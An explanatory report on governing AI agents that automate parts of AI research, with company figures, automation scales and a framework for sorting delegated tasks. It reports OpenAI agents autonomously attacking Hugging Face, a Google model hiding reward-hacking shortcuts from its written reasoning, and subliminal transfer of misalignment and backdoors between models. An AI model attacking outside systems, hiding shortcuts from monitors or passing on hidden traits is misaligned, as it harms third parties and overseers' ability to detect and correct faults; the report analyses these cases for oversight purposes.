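# Governing AI systems that speed up AI research

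## How AI models are built and which parts AI now does

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what the field can currently do. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (GPT and the coding agent Codex) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). For most of the field's history, people did every step of the work. They now hand a growing share of it to agents, AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, writing and running code as they go. AI research automation means giving AI systems work that goes into building AI systems. The *Technical primer* that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published on 30 November 2026 describes agents that write code, repair research infrastructure and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose and test their own ideas, though people still set the priorities and judge which results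 to pursue.

In partial automation, AI does some of this work and people do the rest. This is enough to create a development loop, in which each model helps build its successor. Recursive self-improvement is the limiting case, in which AI designs and builds its own successors without human involvement. *How to govern self-improving AI* (Ginns, Preston and Murray, 2026) divides it into four tasks that the system performs: proposing, implementing, evaluating and integrating changes. If a person still does any of the four, the automation is partial. Anthropic's June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, which draws on the company's internal data, says that Anthropic has not reached recursive self-improvement and that reaching it is possible but not inevitable.

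The idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to a 1965 passage by the mathematician I. J. Good, which Salvaggio (2026) quotes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned that such a machine "could design even better machines", and that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument starts from a machine that already beats people at everything, so it offers no guidance on the years before such a machine exists. It also assumes that a better designer will keep finding improvements, whatever the supply of chips, electricity and time for experiments. Salvaggio is sceptical of the term "recursive self-improvement" too, and asks what the "self" refers to.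 The question is fair given current evidence that people and models share nearly every stage of the work.

### Choosing directions and writing code

Work on a new model starts with decisions about what to try, and people still make most of them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a snapshot from September, sorts the output of the company's agents by phase of research. High-level planning made up a very small fraction of that output, although agents were doing more of every kind of work than in January.

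Anthropic has tested how well its models choose the next step in research. Its staff took 129 moments from real working sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the human had picked the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. This selection favors the models because the human had chosen poorly in every case. On 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time.

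At OpenAI, AI has taken on slightly more of the research. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises interviews that OpenAI released in November. Staff said that humans came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that Codex helped generate key insights for the pretraining (main training run) of GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained about the agents' research judgment and "AI slop".

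Writing code has changed far more. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Both figures cover the company's whole codebase, and only part of that is training code. Anthropic also says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure only quantity. When it polled 130 research staff in March, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, since developers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them.

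People still supply the goal and review the result, though an automated Claude reviewer also reads each proposed change before it merges. Anthropic looked back at past incidents on the claude.ai website and found that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Performance also varies considerably by type of code. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex tasks in inference coding (the code that runs a finished model).

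Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an older, narrower system that shows clearly how such code feeds back into the loop. Gemini models propose programs, and automated evaluators run and score them. A database stores the results, and an evolutionary procedure picks which programs go into the next round of prompts. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up large matrix multiplications, which made a vital piece of Gemini's code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. (This implies that the code took up about a twentieth of the training time.) Its rule for scheduling work in data centres recovers on average 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide, and Google also adopted its simplification of an arithmetic circuit for a coming AI chip.

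A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool in designing its next chips. In two days, the system found better policies for managing cached data, a job that had previously taken people months. It depends on automatic scoring, so it suits problems where a program can check the answer, and somebody has to find those problems and set up the check.

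### Preparing data and running small experiments

A model learns from data that somebody has to collect, clean and select. In *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop held in July 2025, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) say that companies use language models as judges at massive scale to filter training data, among other tasks. Models also write training data. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said at the launch of GPT-5 in 2025 that the previous model had helped generate data to train the next, and that this foreshadowed a "recursive self-improvement loop". At this stage people mostly choose the criteria, since no staff could read everything the judges keep or discard.

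Researchers try out ideas on small models before they commit to an expensive run. Anthropic tests this kind of work by giving each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic warns against reading the 52x as a speedup of real training, because the number depends on how inefficient the starting code is. The results are more useful for comparing models with each other and with a skilled human.

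In that test people fix the goal and the measure of success. Anthropic loosened the first of these a little in an experiment it published in April 2026, on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a gap that the researchers closed:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, which cost roughly $18,000 in computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

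OpenAI has published the fullest figures on the volume of such work. It reports that median Codex use in its research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. By mid-August the research organisation as a whole was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of running time, for every workday of human labour. Before June the agents' total had still been below the humans'. In October the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, equivalent to about two agents running around the clock, after an elevenfold rise over five months. The Rundown AI points out that running time is a poor measure of the quality of the output.

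Between March and October, the share of delegated tasks that OpenAI's agents finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that takes a human two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that takes four to eight hours. Part of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate, since the mix of tasks changed. In September, OpenAI announced that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In the six months before the announcement, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention.

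### The main training run and later training

In the main training run, the company feeds the prepared data through the model on thousands of chips, and a crash or hidden bug can waste a great deal of money. AI agents now monitor these runs and repair what breaks. The best-known account is OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (February 2026), which calls that model the company's first to be "instrumental in creating itself". Staff used early versions of the model to monitor and debug the training of later versions, track patterns over the course of training, propose fixes, and build tools that showed researchers how the new model's behaviour differed from its predecessors'. People ran the project throughout. The account is a product announcement, and it does not estimate how long the same work would have taken without the model.

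Anthropic gives more detail about a comparable incident, in which a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computing cluster and little else. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to an obscure debugging flag and confirmed a fix in about two hours. People would normally have needed two or three days. OpenAI's agents also do well at checks on training runs, succeeding 79% of the time, the figure in the headline of Udinmwen's article.

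After the main training run, developers train the model further on tasks and feedback. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader (a program, often itself an AI model) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. Each task needs an environment, a simulated setting for the model to act in. At a workshop described by Toner and colleagues, an employee of a frontier AI company said he had used internal AI tools to generate around a thousand environments, far more than he could have made himself. Developers also use language models in safety training.

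People still decide whether to start, scale or stop a training run. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents had launched an autonomous cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In July 2026, OpenAI's management then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, while staff hardened the research environments and extended monitoring.

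### Evaluation and the decision to use or release

Evaluation means testing what the finished model can do and how it behaves. AI now does some of this work, and sometimes judges itself. During early testing of GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI researcher wanted to know how much more work the model was getting done per turn. The model devised simple text classifiers to estimate this, ran them over all the session logs and wrote up a favourable conclusion. At Anthropic, Claude judges whether a Claude coding session counts as a success.

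People still decide whether to release a model, and they still make many smaller decisions of the same kind. In one case Anthropic describes, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to put the fix into use. But public release is a late point at which to examine a model, because companies often use new models in their own research first, as Toner and colleagues found. This internal deployment closes the development loop, since the new model is then helping to build its successor.

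### Why a rule that waits for full automation comes late

The effects that make full recursive self-improvement worrying build up gradually, while people are still involved. A law or company policy that applied its safeguards only to the full case would therefore not cover that buildup. Such a rule would have the advantage of being narrow. Some observers see AI in research as a mundane tool, comparable to a spreadsheet replacing paper, and a rule that covered every use of AI would apply to every programmer who accepts a suggested line of code.

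Speed is the easiest to see. Claude led only 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026, yet the independent evaluator METR estimated that the company's models were improving at about twice their historical rate. Anthropic expects the acceleration to compound even if Claude never learns to choose problems well, because each researcher can then steer far more work. What holds the pace back is Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a fraction p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole becomes

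1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Suppose AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster: the whole then goes about 3.6 times faster, and no improvement in that 80% could ever push it past five. So partial automation has a ceiling as long as the human share stays fixed. A multiple of three or four would still be plenty to upset a regulator. A safety test that takes six months to develop would arrive after the equivalent of nearly two years of progress at the old pace. AISI gives this as a central concern, that faster progress could outrun the work of measuring capabilities, assessing risks and testing safeguards.

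People also start to lose their understanding of the work early. Toner and colleagues expect automated research to produce fewer outputs that people can read and to leave less time for reading them, while competition pushes companies to move fast anyway. There are already signs of this. Human code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and one employee there said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". At OpenAI, attendance has dropped at the office hours that several teams set up to help colleagues with failing experiments, and one team has stopped holding them. This did remove a bottleneck, as OpenAI says, but it may also mean that fewer people know how the infrastructure works. A company would need those people if it later wanted to take the work back from its agents.

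Faults can pass from one model to the next with even less automation. A model that filters data helps determine what its successor learns from, and a model that grades answers helps determine which behaviors training strengthens. If a grader favors confident wrong answers, the model being trained can learn to give them, and may then grade the model after it. AISI notes that each generation shapes the next more as AI does a greater share of the work. Anthropic discusses the danger mainly for full automation, where it fears that today's rare instances of misalignment (a model acting against its developers' intentions) could compound from one generation to the next. It also allows that well-aligned models might find solutions people have missed. It is uncertain which will happen, but faults can already pass between models through data filtering and grading.

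A rule that applies only when no person takes part would also be easy to avoid. A company could keep one engineer to approve changes that the engineer no longer understands, and its automation would still officially count as partial. Regulators also could not count on advance warning of full automation, because the experts at the 2025 workshop disagreed about how AI research works, and Toner and colleagues concluded that new data might not settle whether an explosive acceleration was coming.

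## Deciding which delegated tasks need governing

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI has not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, but that some components of that research are becoming automated while humans remain involved. Anthropic and OpenAI could also say that they have automated some components. A regulator or risk officer can do little with that statement without knowing which components, because it covers both an agent that tidies an internal web page and an agent that writes the reward calculation for the next model.

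Toner and colleagues list the tasks in AI research by job, which is a natural place to start. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results, divide up computing power and design benchmarks. Research engineers write the code for experiments, watch for crashes, fix bugs, find efficiency gains, build simulated environments and produce datasets. The list is a good checklist, but it does not separate risky tasks from harmless ones. For example, engineers both watch for crashes and produce datasets, but missing a crash usually wastes some computing time, while a flaw in a dataset can end up in the next model.

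### Four questions to ask of each task

Whether a delegated task needs governing depends mostly on whether the work shapes the successor, whether the company can undo it, whether anyone would notice a fault, and who checks it independently. These questions apply to a task, meaning one kind of output that goes to one place, rather than to an agent or a team, because the same coding agent may work on a billing page and on training code on the same day.

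Delegated work shapes the next model when a different output would change what that model learns from, what its training rewards, or which design the company chooses to train. A looser definition would be too broad to be useful, because nearly everything an AI company does affects the next model in some way. In April 2026, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut a class of API errors (failures where one program calls another) by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge told Anthropic that a person would have needed four years. Although this was a lot of delegated work, little of it is likely to shape the next model. That would change if the company later trained on records of the work, so whoever classifies the tasks has to track where each output is used next.

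How easily the company can undo a piece of work depends on when it tries. Before a training run starts, undoing a change means editing a file. During the run, it means going back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the change, and repeating the training done since. After the run, the company can't simply delete a learned habit from the model, so it has to train against the habit or train the model again. If the model has meanwhile written data or graded answers for another model, staff also have to find everything it touched. It is therefore more useful to ask how long the work will stay easy to undo than whether it can be undone, and to schedule the check within that time.

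Some faults crash a job or break a website, while others leave every test passing. Automated reviewers can miss even the visible faults, as Anthropic found when it looked back at its own incidents. A flaw in what a model has learned may stay hidden until someone thinks to measure it. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning. Nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark that measures the ability did not exist yet.

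A check is independent if the cause of a fault would not also make the checker miss it. A second copy of the same model is a poor independent check, as the experiments on training data illustrate. A person who reads only the agent's summary of its work is not much better. Tests that AI helped to design raise the same concern, and it is harder to resolve in their case.

Some answers matter more than others, so they can't simply be added up into a score. If the work cannot affect the successor model, ordinary code review and security rules are enough. Those security rules may still need to be strict, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face did harm that had nothing to do with shaping a future model. If the work can affect the successor, noticing a fault matters more than being able to undo it, since nobody reverses a change that seems to be working. A task that can fail without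 visible signs and has no independent check therefore belongs in the most closely governed group, even if a single command could undo the work. If nobody knows the answer to a question, it is safest to assume the unfavourable one.

All this takes time, and human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Putting every training-related change in the top group would either stall the work or turn approval into a formality. The top group therefore has to stay small, which is possible only if the sorting distinguishes between tasks that sound alike.

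### Training code

A training program turns what a company wants from a model into a number. In the main training run, the number is a loss, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the data, and the program adjusts the model to lower it. In reinforcement learning, the number is a reward, and the program adjusts the model to raise it. The program has no record of what the engineers meant, so if the calculation is slightly wrong, the model learns from it as thoroughly as it would have learned from the right one.

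The arithmetic of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, shows how small an error can matter. The model makes several attempts at the same task and a grader scores each one. Training then strengthens or weakens each attempt according to its advantage:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

A scoring bug cancels out if it adds the same amount to every attempt's score, but not if it favours some attempts. Suppose four attempts are all correct and should all score 1, but an error gives 1.01 to the two longest. The average is then 1.005 and the standard deviation 0.005, so the long attempts get an advantage of +1 and the short ones −1, the same as if two right answers had scored 1 and two wrong ones 0. When the attempts are otherwise equally good, a 1% error therefore trains the model to write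 more as strongly as it would be trained to prefer right answers over wrong ones. Some versions of the method skip dividing by the standard deviation, which removes the amplification but not the bias. After many thousands of tasks the successor is long-winded, and an engineer watching the average score has seen it rise throughout.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of reward hacking, which means taking shortcuts that earn a high score without properly doing the task. Google has described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for these shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcuts, or by still taking them but no longer mentioning them.

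This model mostly did the latter. According to the passage of Google's safety report that Cheng quotes, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent during training, while features of the solutions that go with reward hacking rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If shortcuts became more common in step with those features, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as frequent. In a comparable run, after Google had made the reasoning no longer visible, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This suggests that the penalty caused the change, though one small run is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a production model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model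 writes in its reasoning.

A mistake like this in reward code affects training in the same way whether a person or an agent makes it, so the case is relevant to delegation. It also shows how hard such mistakes are to notice. Anyone who monitored this model by reading its reasoning would have seen it mention shortcuts less often and might well have concluded that the penalty was working. An independent check would have to examine the solutions themselves, using tests that play no part in the reward.

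Much training code is far less worrying. When AlphaEvolve sped up a matrix multiplication in Gemini's training, the new code was supposed to produce the same results as the old code in less time, which an engineer can check by running both. Rules for training code should distinguish changes to what the program calculates from changes to how fast it calculates it, though speedups that come from rounding numbers more coarsely call for a little caution.

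### Data pipelines

A data pipeline filters and generates the material a model learns from, and weights it by setting how often each source appears. Each of these steps can bias a successor model even if no one writes a false or harmful sentence.

A slight preference in an AI filter can compound when successive models share it. Suppose 10% of the documents in a collection have an overconfident tone, and an AI judge keeps 60% of those but only 50% of the rest. After one pass, the overconfident share is 11.8%. If each new model has the same preference and filters the documents the last one kept, the share reaches about 22% after five rounds, though no single round raises it by more than three percentage points. Real drift would probably be slower, because the example assumes that nobody adds fresh data or corrects the judge. Someone who counted the overconfident documents would also detect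 the drift.

Counting fails against subliminal learning, an effect Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) describe the original design and repeat part of it in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. In that design, researchers give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance by instructing it that it loves owls. The teacher then produces unrelated material, such as sequences of numbers. The researchers remove anything that refers to the trait and use the rest to train a "student", which starts out as the same model the teacher was made from. A control student trains on numbers from a model without the trait. When asked for its favourite animal, the teacher's student names owls more often than the control does. The 2025 experiments also found that misalignment could pass to a student in this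 way, and that code and written reasoning could carry a trait, as numbers could.

The reproduction confirmed the effect, which was sometimes very large. With Alibaba's Qwen model, a student trained on ordinary numbers named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its answers about politicians, compared with about 78% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher with a preference for Trump. Van der Weijden and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell a trait-carrying teacher's numbers from the control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. The effect grew stronger when the teacher could use only one-digit numbers, although they had expected it to weaken because these leave less room for a hidden signal. Restricting AI-written data to a narrow format therefore doesn't prevent the effect.

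Other results from the same work were weaker. Chess moves transmitted the traits less well than numbers did. The student model's preference for some animals fell after training on numbers that were supposed to raise it. Mistral's Ministral model showed almost no effect, and nobody yet knows why.

Several other tests in 2026 found that more kinds of traits can pass from a teacher model to its student. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), training on unrelated data raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8%. Another student partly acquired a backdoor (a behaviour that occurs only when a trigger appears), although its training data contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Students do not always acquire the teacher's own trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a related trait can pass more strongly, so a company that tests a successor only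 for its predecessor's known faults may miss others.

Graders can pass traits on as well. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model trained with GRPO learned only from its own outputs and the scores of an AI judge with a hidden preference. Transfer of the trait was established in only 17 of the 48 set-ups, and two of the others failed a validity check before any judging began. Transfer disappeared when the researchers removed only the difference between this judge's scores and those of a judge without the preference. The result is therefore directly relevant to companies that let one model grade another.

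Researchers dispute how far any of this applies in practice. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) describes tests of whether preferences for cats, dogs and tigers transfer between Qwen and OLMo, an open model from a different family. In both directions, the students' preferences ended up close to where they started or below it. Similarly, the researchers in the judge experiment detected no transfer when they built the judge on another model. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) goes further and, in its title, attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. The reproduction with Qwen used LoRA, but the 2025 experiments relied largely on OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI does not disclose its method. If the title is right, hidden signals are a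 much smaller risk for a company that adjusts the whole model, though a plainly biased filter would still do damage.

The finding about model families is the most useful one for sorting tasks, because it means the risk depends on which model wrote, filtered or graded the data and on whether the model trained on that data shares the same base. A company that uses one version of a model to make data for another version is exposed to this risk. The experiments don't cover a successor that the same company trains from scratch, which falls somewhere between the cases they tested.

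*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences transferred through training data in all eight new kinds of task it tested, even after the data was filtered with keyword rules and an AI judge. The paper also offers a method that can identify and prevent the transfer without harming task performance. Even without that method, a company can check doubtful data by training one small student on it and another on control data, then comparing them before the successor learns from either. This takes time and chips, and it finds only the traits that somebody tests for.

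### Experiment planning

Every experiment uses chips that another experiment could have used. Anthropic argues that progress in large-scale research depends mostly on tools and resources, which determine how many experiments a company can run and how quickly. Whoever chooses which experiments to run therefore has a good deal of influence over the next model, even if they write none of its code.

Anthropic's April 2026 experiment on weak models supervising strong ones shows what agents can do with this power under fairly tight limits. The Claude agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared findings with agents working in parallel and tried again. They scored 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers, but they also had roughly ten times as long. The agents worked for 800 hours, while two people working ordinary hours for a week would put in about 80 between them. The agents' research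 was still cheap, at about $22 of computing an hour.

Anthropic says the only meaningful human role was setting the direction. That role was large because people wrote the rubric that determined which results counted as progress. If the agents had also written the rubric, there would have been less reason to trust the 97% score. Even with a human-written rubric, the score did not establish that the method would work where the company needed it, because the method transferred poorly to production-scale models.

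The harm from a poor planner builds up slowly. An agent might mildly prefer, as people do, experiments that produce quick, clean scores. *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper by 35 researchers, calls coding the clearest route to self-improvement because tests give immediate feedback on software, while feedback in robotics, science and medicine is slower and more expensive (covered in The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors*, 2026). Within a company, making a model better at coding yields a score overnight, whereas finding out whether it behaves well when it believes nobody is watching may take weeks and end in an argument about what the result means. The agent therefore fills more of the queue with coding. At the next planning meeting, only the coding ideas have evidence behind them, so managers reasonably back those. The company ends up with a successor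 that is better at coding, without having learned more about how it behaves.

Planning is hard to check, even though a company can change the queue of experiments at any time, because there is no mistake for a reviewer to find and an experiment that never ran leaves no bad result. Human planners have favourites too, but these vary across a research department, while copies of one model are likely to share the same ones. A company can at least have its agents record the proposals they rejected, so that a person can see what the queue left out, and reserve some computing power for experiments that people choose.

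### Published tier schemes

Several groups have proposed ready-made tiers, and the two with the clearest levels rank a system mainly by how much the AI decides. In the 35 Chinese researchers' scheme, AI at Level 1 carries out upgrades that humans designed. At Level 2 it finds its own weaknesses and chooses how to fix them. At Levels 3 and 4 it also makes choices about its further learning and about how it changes once in use, and at Level 5 it can redesign the whole improvement process. The researchers sorted 491 existing papers into these levels and put 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9% at Level 5. These figures cover published research, so they don't show what share of companies' systems is at each level. Sustained gains from one model generation to the next remain an open problem.

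The levels don't show who can stop the process. Even at Level 5, people may set the objectives, protect the evaluations, control access to resources and veto a release, so The Rundown AI considers the label an incomplete guide to safety. Work at the bottom of the scale can also be risky, because an agent that writes a reward calculation to a human's design is at Level 1 but can still introduce the kind of small error that GRPO amplifies.

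Huxiu's July commentary *当AI开始自己造自己* (2026) ("When AI starts building itself") proposes safeguards that tighten across five tiers of AI involvement in research. Ordinary research assistance would need no extra limits. Automatic optimisation towards a fixed goal would have to run in isolation and be logged. A system that proposes its own hypotheses and changes its own structure would have restricted access to resources and undergo compulsory outside testing. One that does most of the research would need a special licence and continuous audit. The commentary would in principle ban unsupervised development of full recursive self-improvement and require joint international assessment of every experiment with it.

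Huxiu criticises the OpenAI and Anthropic proposals for starting from a model's capabilities and catastrophic risk without examining the separate steps of the development loop. It proposes four "gates" that apply regardless of tier. They restrict what a system may change by itself, control its use of key resources, stop any one system from carrying out the whole cycle including the evaluation, and require a human to approve every major change. The gate on evaluation comes closest to addressing who checks the work independently, and it would apply even to an agent with little freedom. Under the tiers alone, an agent that helps with a data filter would probably count as ordinary assistance and face no requirements.

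The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, focuses on the set-up in which a model works. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks where routine AI development ends and true recursive self-improvement begins, and which set-ups need stricter safeguards. This approach allows for the possibility that the same model is harmless in one set-up and risky in another. The Institute's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* page describes broad agreement that systems capable of self-improvement need a new kind of oversight, but "no consensus on what that should look like".

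Autonomy is a poor guide to whether a single task needs governing, because an agent may have great freedom over work that never reaches a successor, or almost none over a calculation that shapes everything the successor does. Tiers based on autonomy are still useful, since a legislator can write them into a licence and a company can apply them to a whole system without examining thousands of separate tasks. Autonomy also affects the answers to the four questions, because people who no longer choose the goals or read the results are less likely to notice a fault.

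### Six tasks sorted

The table sorts six tasks into three groups. Tasks under "ordinary review" need only the checks any software company would make. For tasks under "record and sample", the company logs each change and someone examines a sample of them. Tasks under "check first" need an independent check before their output can affect the successor. Who then signs off the output is a separate decision.

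How much governing a task needs depends on its details. Data generated by a model from a different family carries less risk of hidden transfer, but a biased filter does just as much harm. One night of experiments could drop to "record and sample" if people chose the question and wrote the rubric, but the plan for a whole quarter should not. Repairing a crashed training job needs stricter governance if the repair changes the reward or the data.

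| Task given to AI | Does it shape the successor? | Can the company undo it? | Would anyone notice a fault? | Independent check | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing API errors in a product | No, unless records of the work become training data | Yes, by restoring the old code | Yes, errors rise quickly | Error counts from live traffic | Ordinary review |
| Making training code run faster | Only if its results differ from the old code's | Yes before the run; later, from a checkpoint | Usually, by comparing old and new results | Correctness tests that people fixed in advance | Record and sample |
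| Repairing crashed training jobs | Sometimes, if the repair changes a training setting | Yes, from a checkpoint, at some cost | A crash, yes; a changed setting, perhaps not | An engineer who compares settings before and after | Record and sample |
| Writing the reward calculation | Yes, directly | Easily only before training uses it | Often not, since the score may rise | Tests of the model's actions that play no part in the reward | Check first |
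| Writing or filtering training data with a model that shares the successor's base | Yes, directly | Easily only before training uses it | Often not, even after filtering | A judge from another model family and a small trial student | Check first |
| Planning a quarter's experiments | Yes, through the designs that get tested | The plan, yes; the computing time, no | Rarely, since unrun experiments leave no results | People who can see the rejected proposals | Check first |

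## Measuring how much of the research AI does

A company that has sorted its tasks still needs to know how many of them AI already does, and how fast that number is rising. Drawing on the 2025 expert workshop, Toner and colleagues concluded that existing evidence, including benchmarks, was not enough to measure or forecast automation, and that nearly all of it came from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. Since then Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has proposed a scale for rating how far AI has taken over a task, and Anthropic has applied it to its own research.

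### Automation levels

Forecasters have mostly relied on indirect measures of automation, such as the growth of computing power or the length of the tasks a model can finish. These are easy to measure, but they miss much of what researchers do, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear test of success. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore starts from a list of the tasks researchers do. It is modeled on O\*NET, a database of about 1,000 US jobs that economists use to study automation. O\*NET's own task descriptions are too broad for this purpose. For computer research scientists, its first listed task is "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does.

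Epoch AI's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories. One category covers watching training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping finished models available to users. The researchers split a task further if AI might take over its parts at very different times. They rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 to 5. The table below illustrates all six levels with one job, repairing a crashed training run. The examples are not Epoch AI's own.

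| Level | What AI does | Example: a training run has crashed |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | Nothing | An engineer reads the logs and finds the cause alone |
| AL1, marginal | Helps occasionally, without changing how the work gets done | The engineer asks a chatbot what an error message means |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person mostly drives and reviews everything | AI summarises the logs and lists likely causes, which the engineer tests |
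| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close direction, while a person makes the decisions and joins the pieces | The engineer chooses which causes to test, and AI runs the tests and writes the fix |
| AL4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves | The engineer asks AI to get the run working again, then approves its fix |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | AI notices the crash, repairs it and restarts the run, and nobody reviews the change |

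Like other scales of autonomy, this one doesn't measure how hard a task is or how much it affects the next model. Claude was probably working at AL4 when it traced crashing jobs to a debugging flag.

Epoch AI calls its ratings "quite subjective", and its list could go out of date. Future systems may not need to write each other memos, for example, or may make progress in ways that look nothing like human research.

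### Anthropic's research automation index

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, applies the same scale to records of actual work. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* ("Claude already leads 26% of internal AI research"), a 2026 article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work logs, Slack messages and other documents, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 kinds of task, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then researched how staff carry out these tasks and how much AI takes part, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

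By this measure, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. It at least collaborated in over 90% of the work but did none of it fully autonomously. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) adds that the company will publish the measures regularly.

These figures imply that at least 64% of the work was at AL3, one level below what the headline number counts. If the rater had moved one in ten of those tasks up a level, the headline number would have risen from 26% to about 32%. A slight change in the rater's strictness could easily explain a change of a few points from one month to the next, though hardly the rise since February.

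The 26% is also much lower than the share of merged code that Claude writes, which was already above 80% in May. The two figures are compatible because Claude can write all the code for a task while an engineer decides what to write, which is AL3, and because much research produces no code. Anyone who quotes either figure as "the share AI does" needs to say what it is a share of.

The zero at AL5 offers limited reassurance. IT之家 describes AL5 as running without human intervention, while Epoch AI's definition allows "little or no" involvement. Under IT之家's stricter wording, one hurried human approval is enough to keep a task at AL4.

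### Choosing the weights

Any index of this kind is a weighted share:

AI-led share = total weight of the tasks AI leads / total weight of all tasks

The weights can matter more than the ratings. Suppose a research team has 60 coding tasks that would each take a person 1 hour, 30 experiments of 4 hours and 10 planning tasks of 20 hours. AI leads 40 of the coding tasks, 6 of the experiments and none of the planning. A person still spends six minutes supervising each coding task that AI leads and an hour supervising each experiment it leads.

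| What counts equally | Calculation | AI-led share |
|---|---|---|
| Each task | 46 / 100 | 46% |
| Each kind of task | (67% + 20% + 0%) / 3 | 29% |
| Each hour a person would have needed | 64 / 380 | 17% |
| Each hour people still spend | 10 / 326 | 3% |

All four figures describe the same team in the same month. Counting tasks gives a fair idea of how often someone has to review AI-led work. Weighting tasks by the hours a person would have needed is a better guide to how much labour AI has replaced. Weighting them by the hours people still spend works poorly, because a task gets almost no weight in the index once AI does it well.

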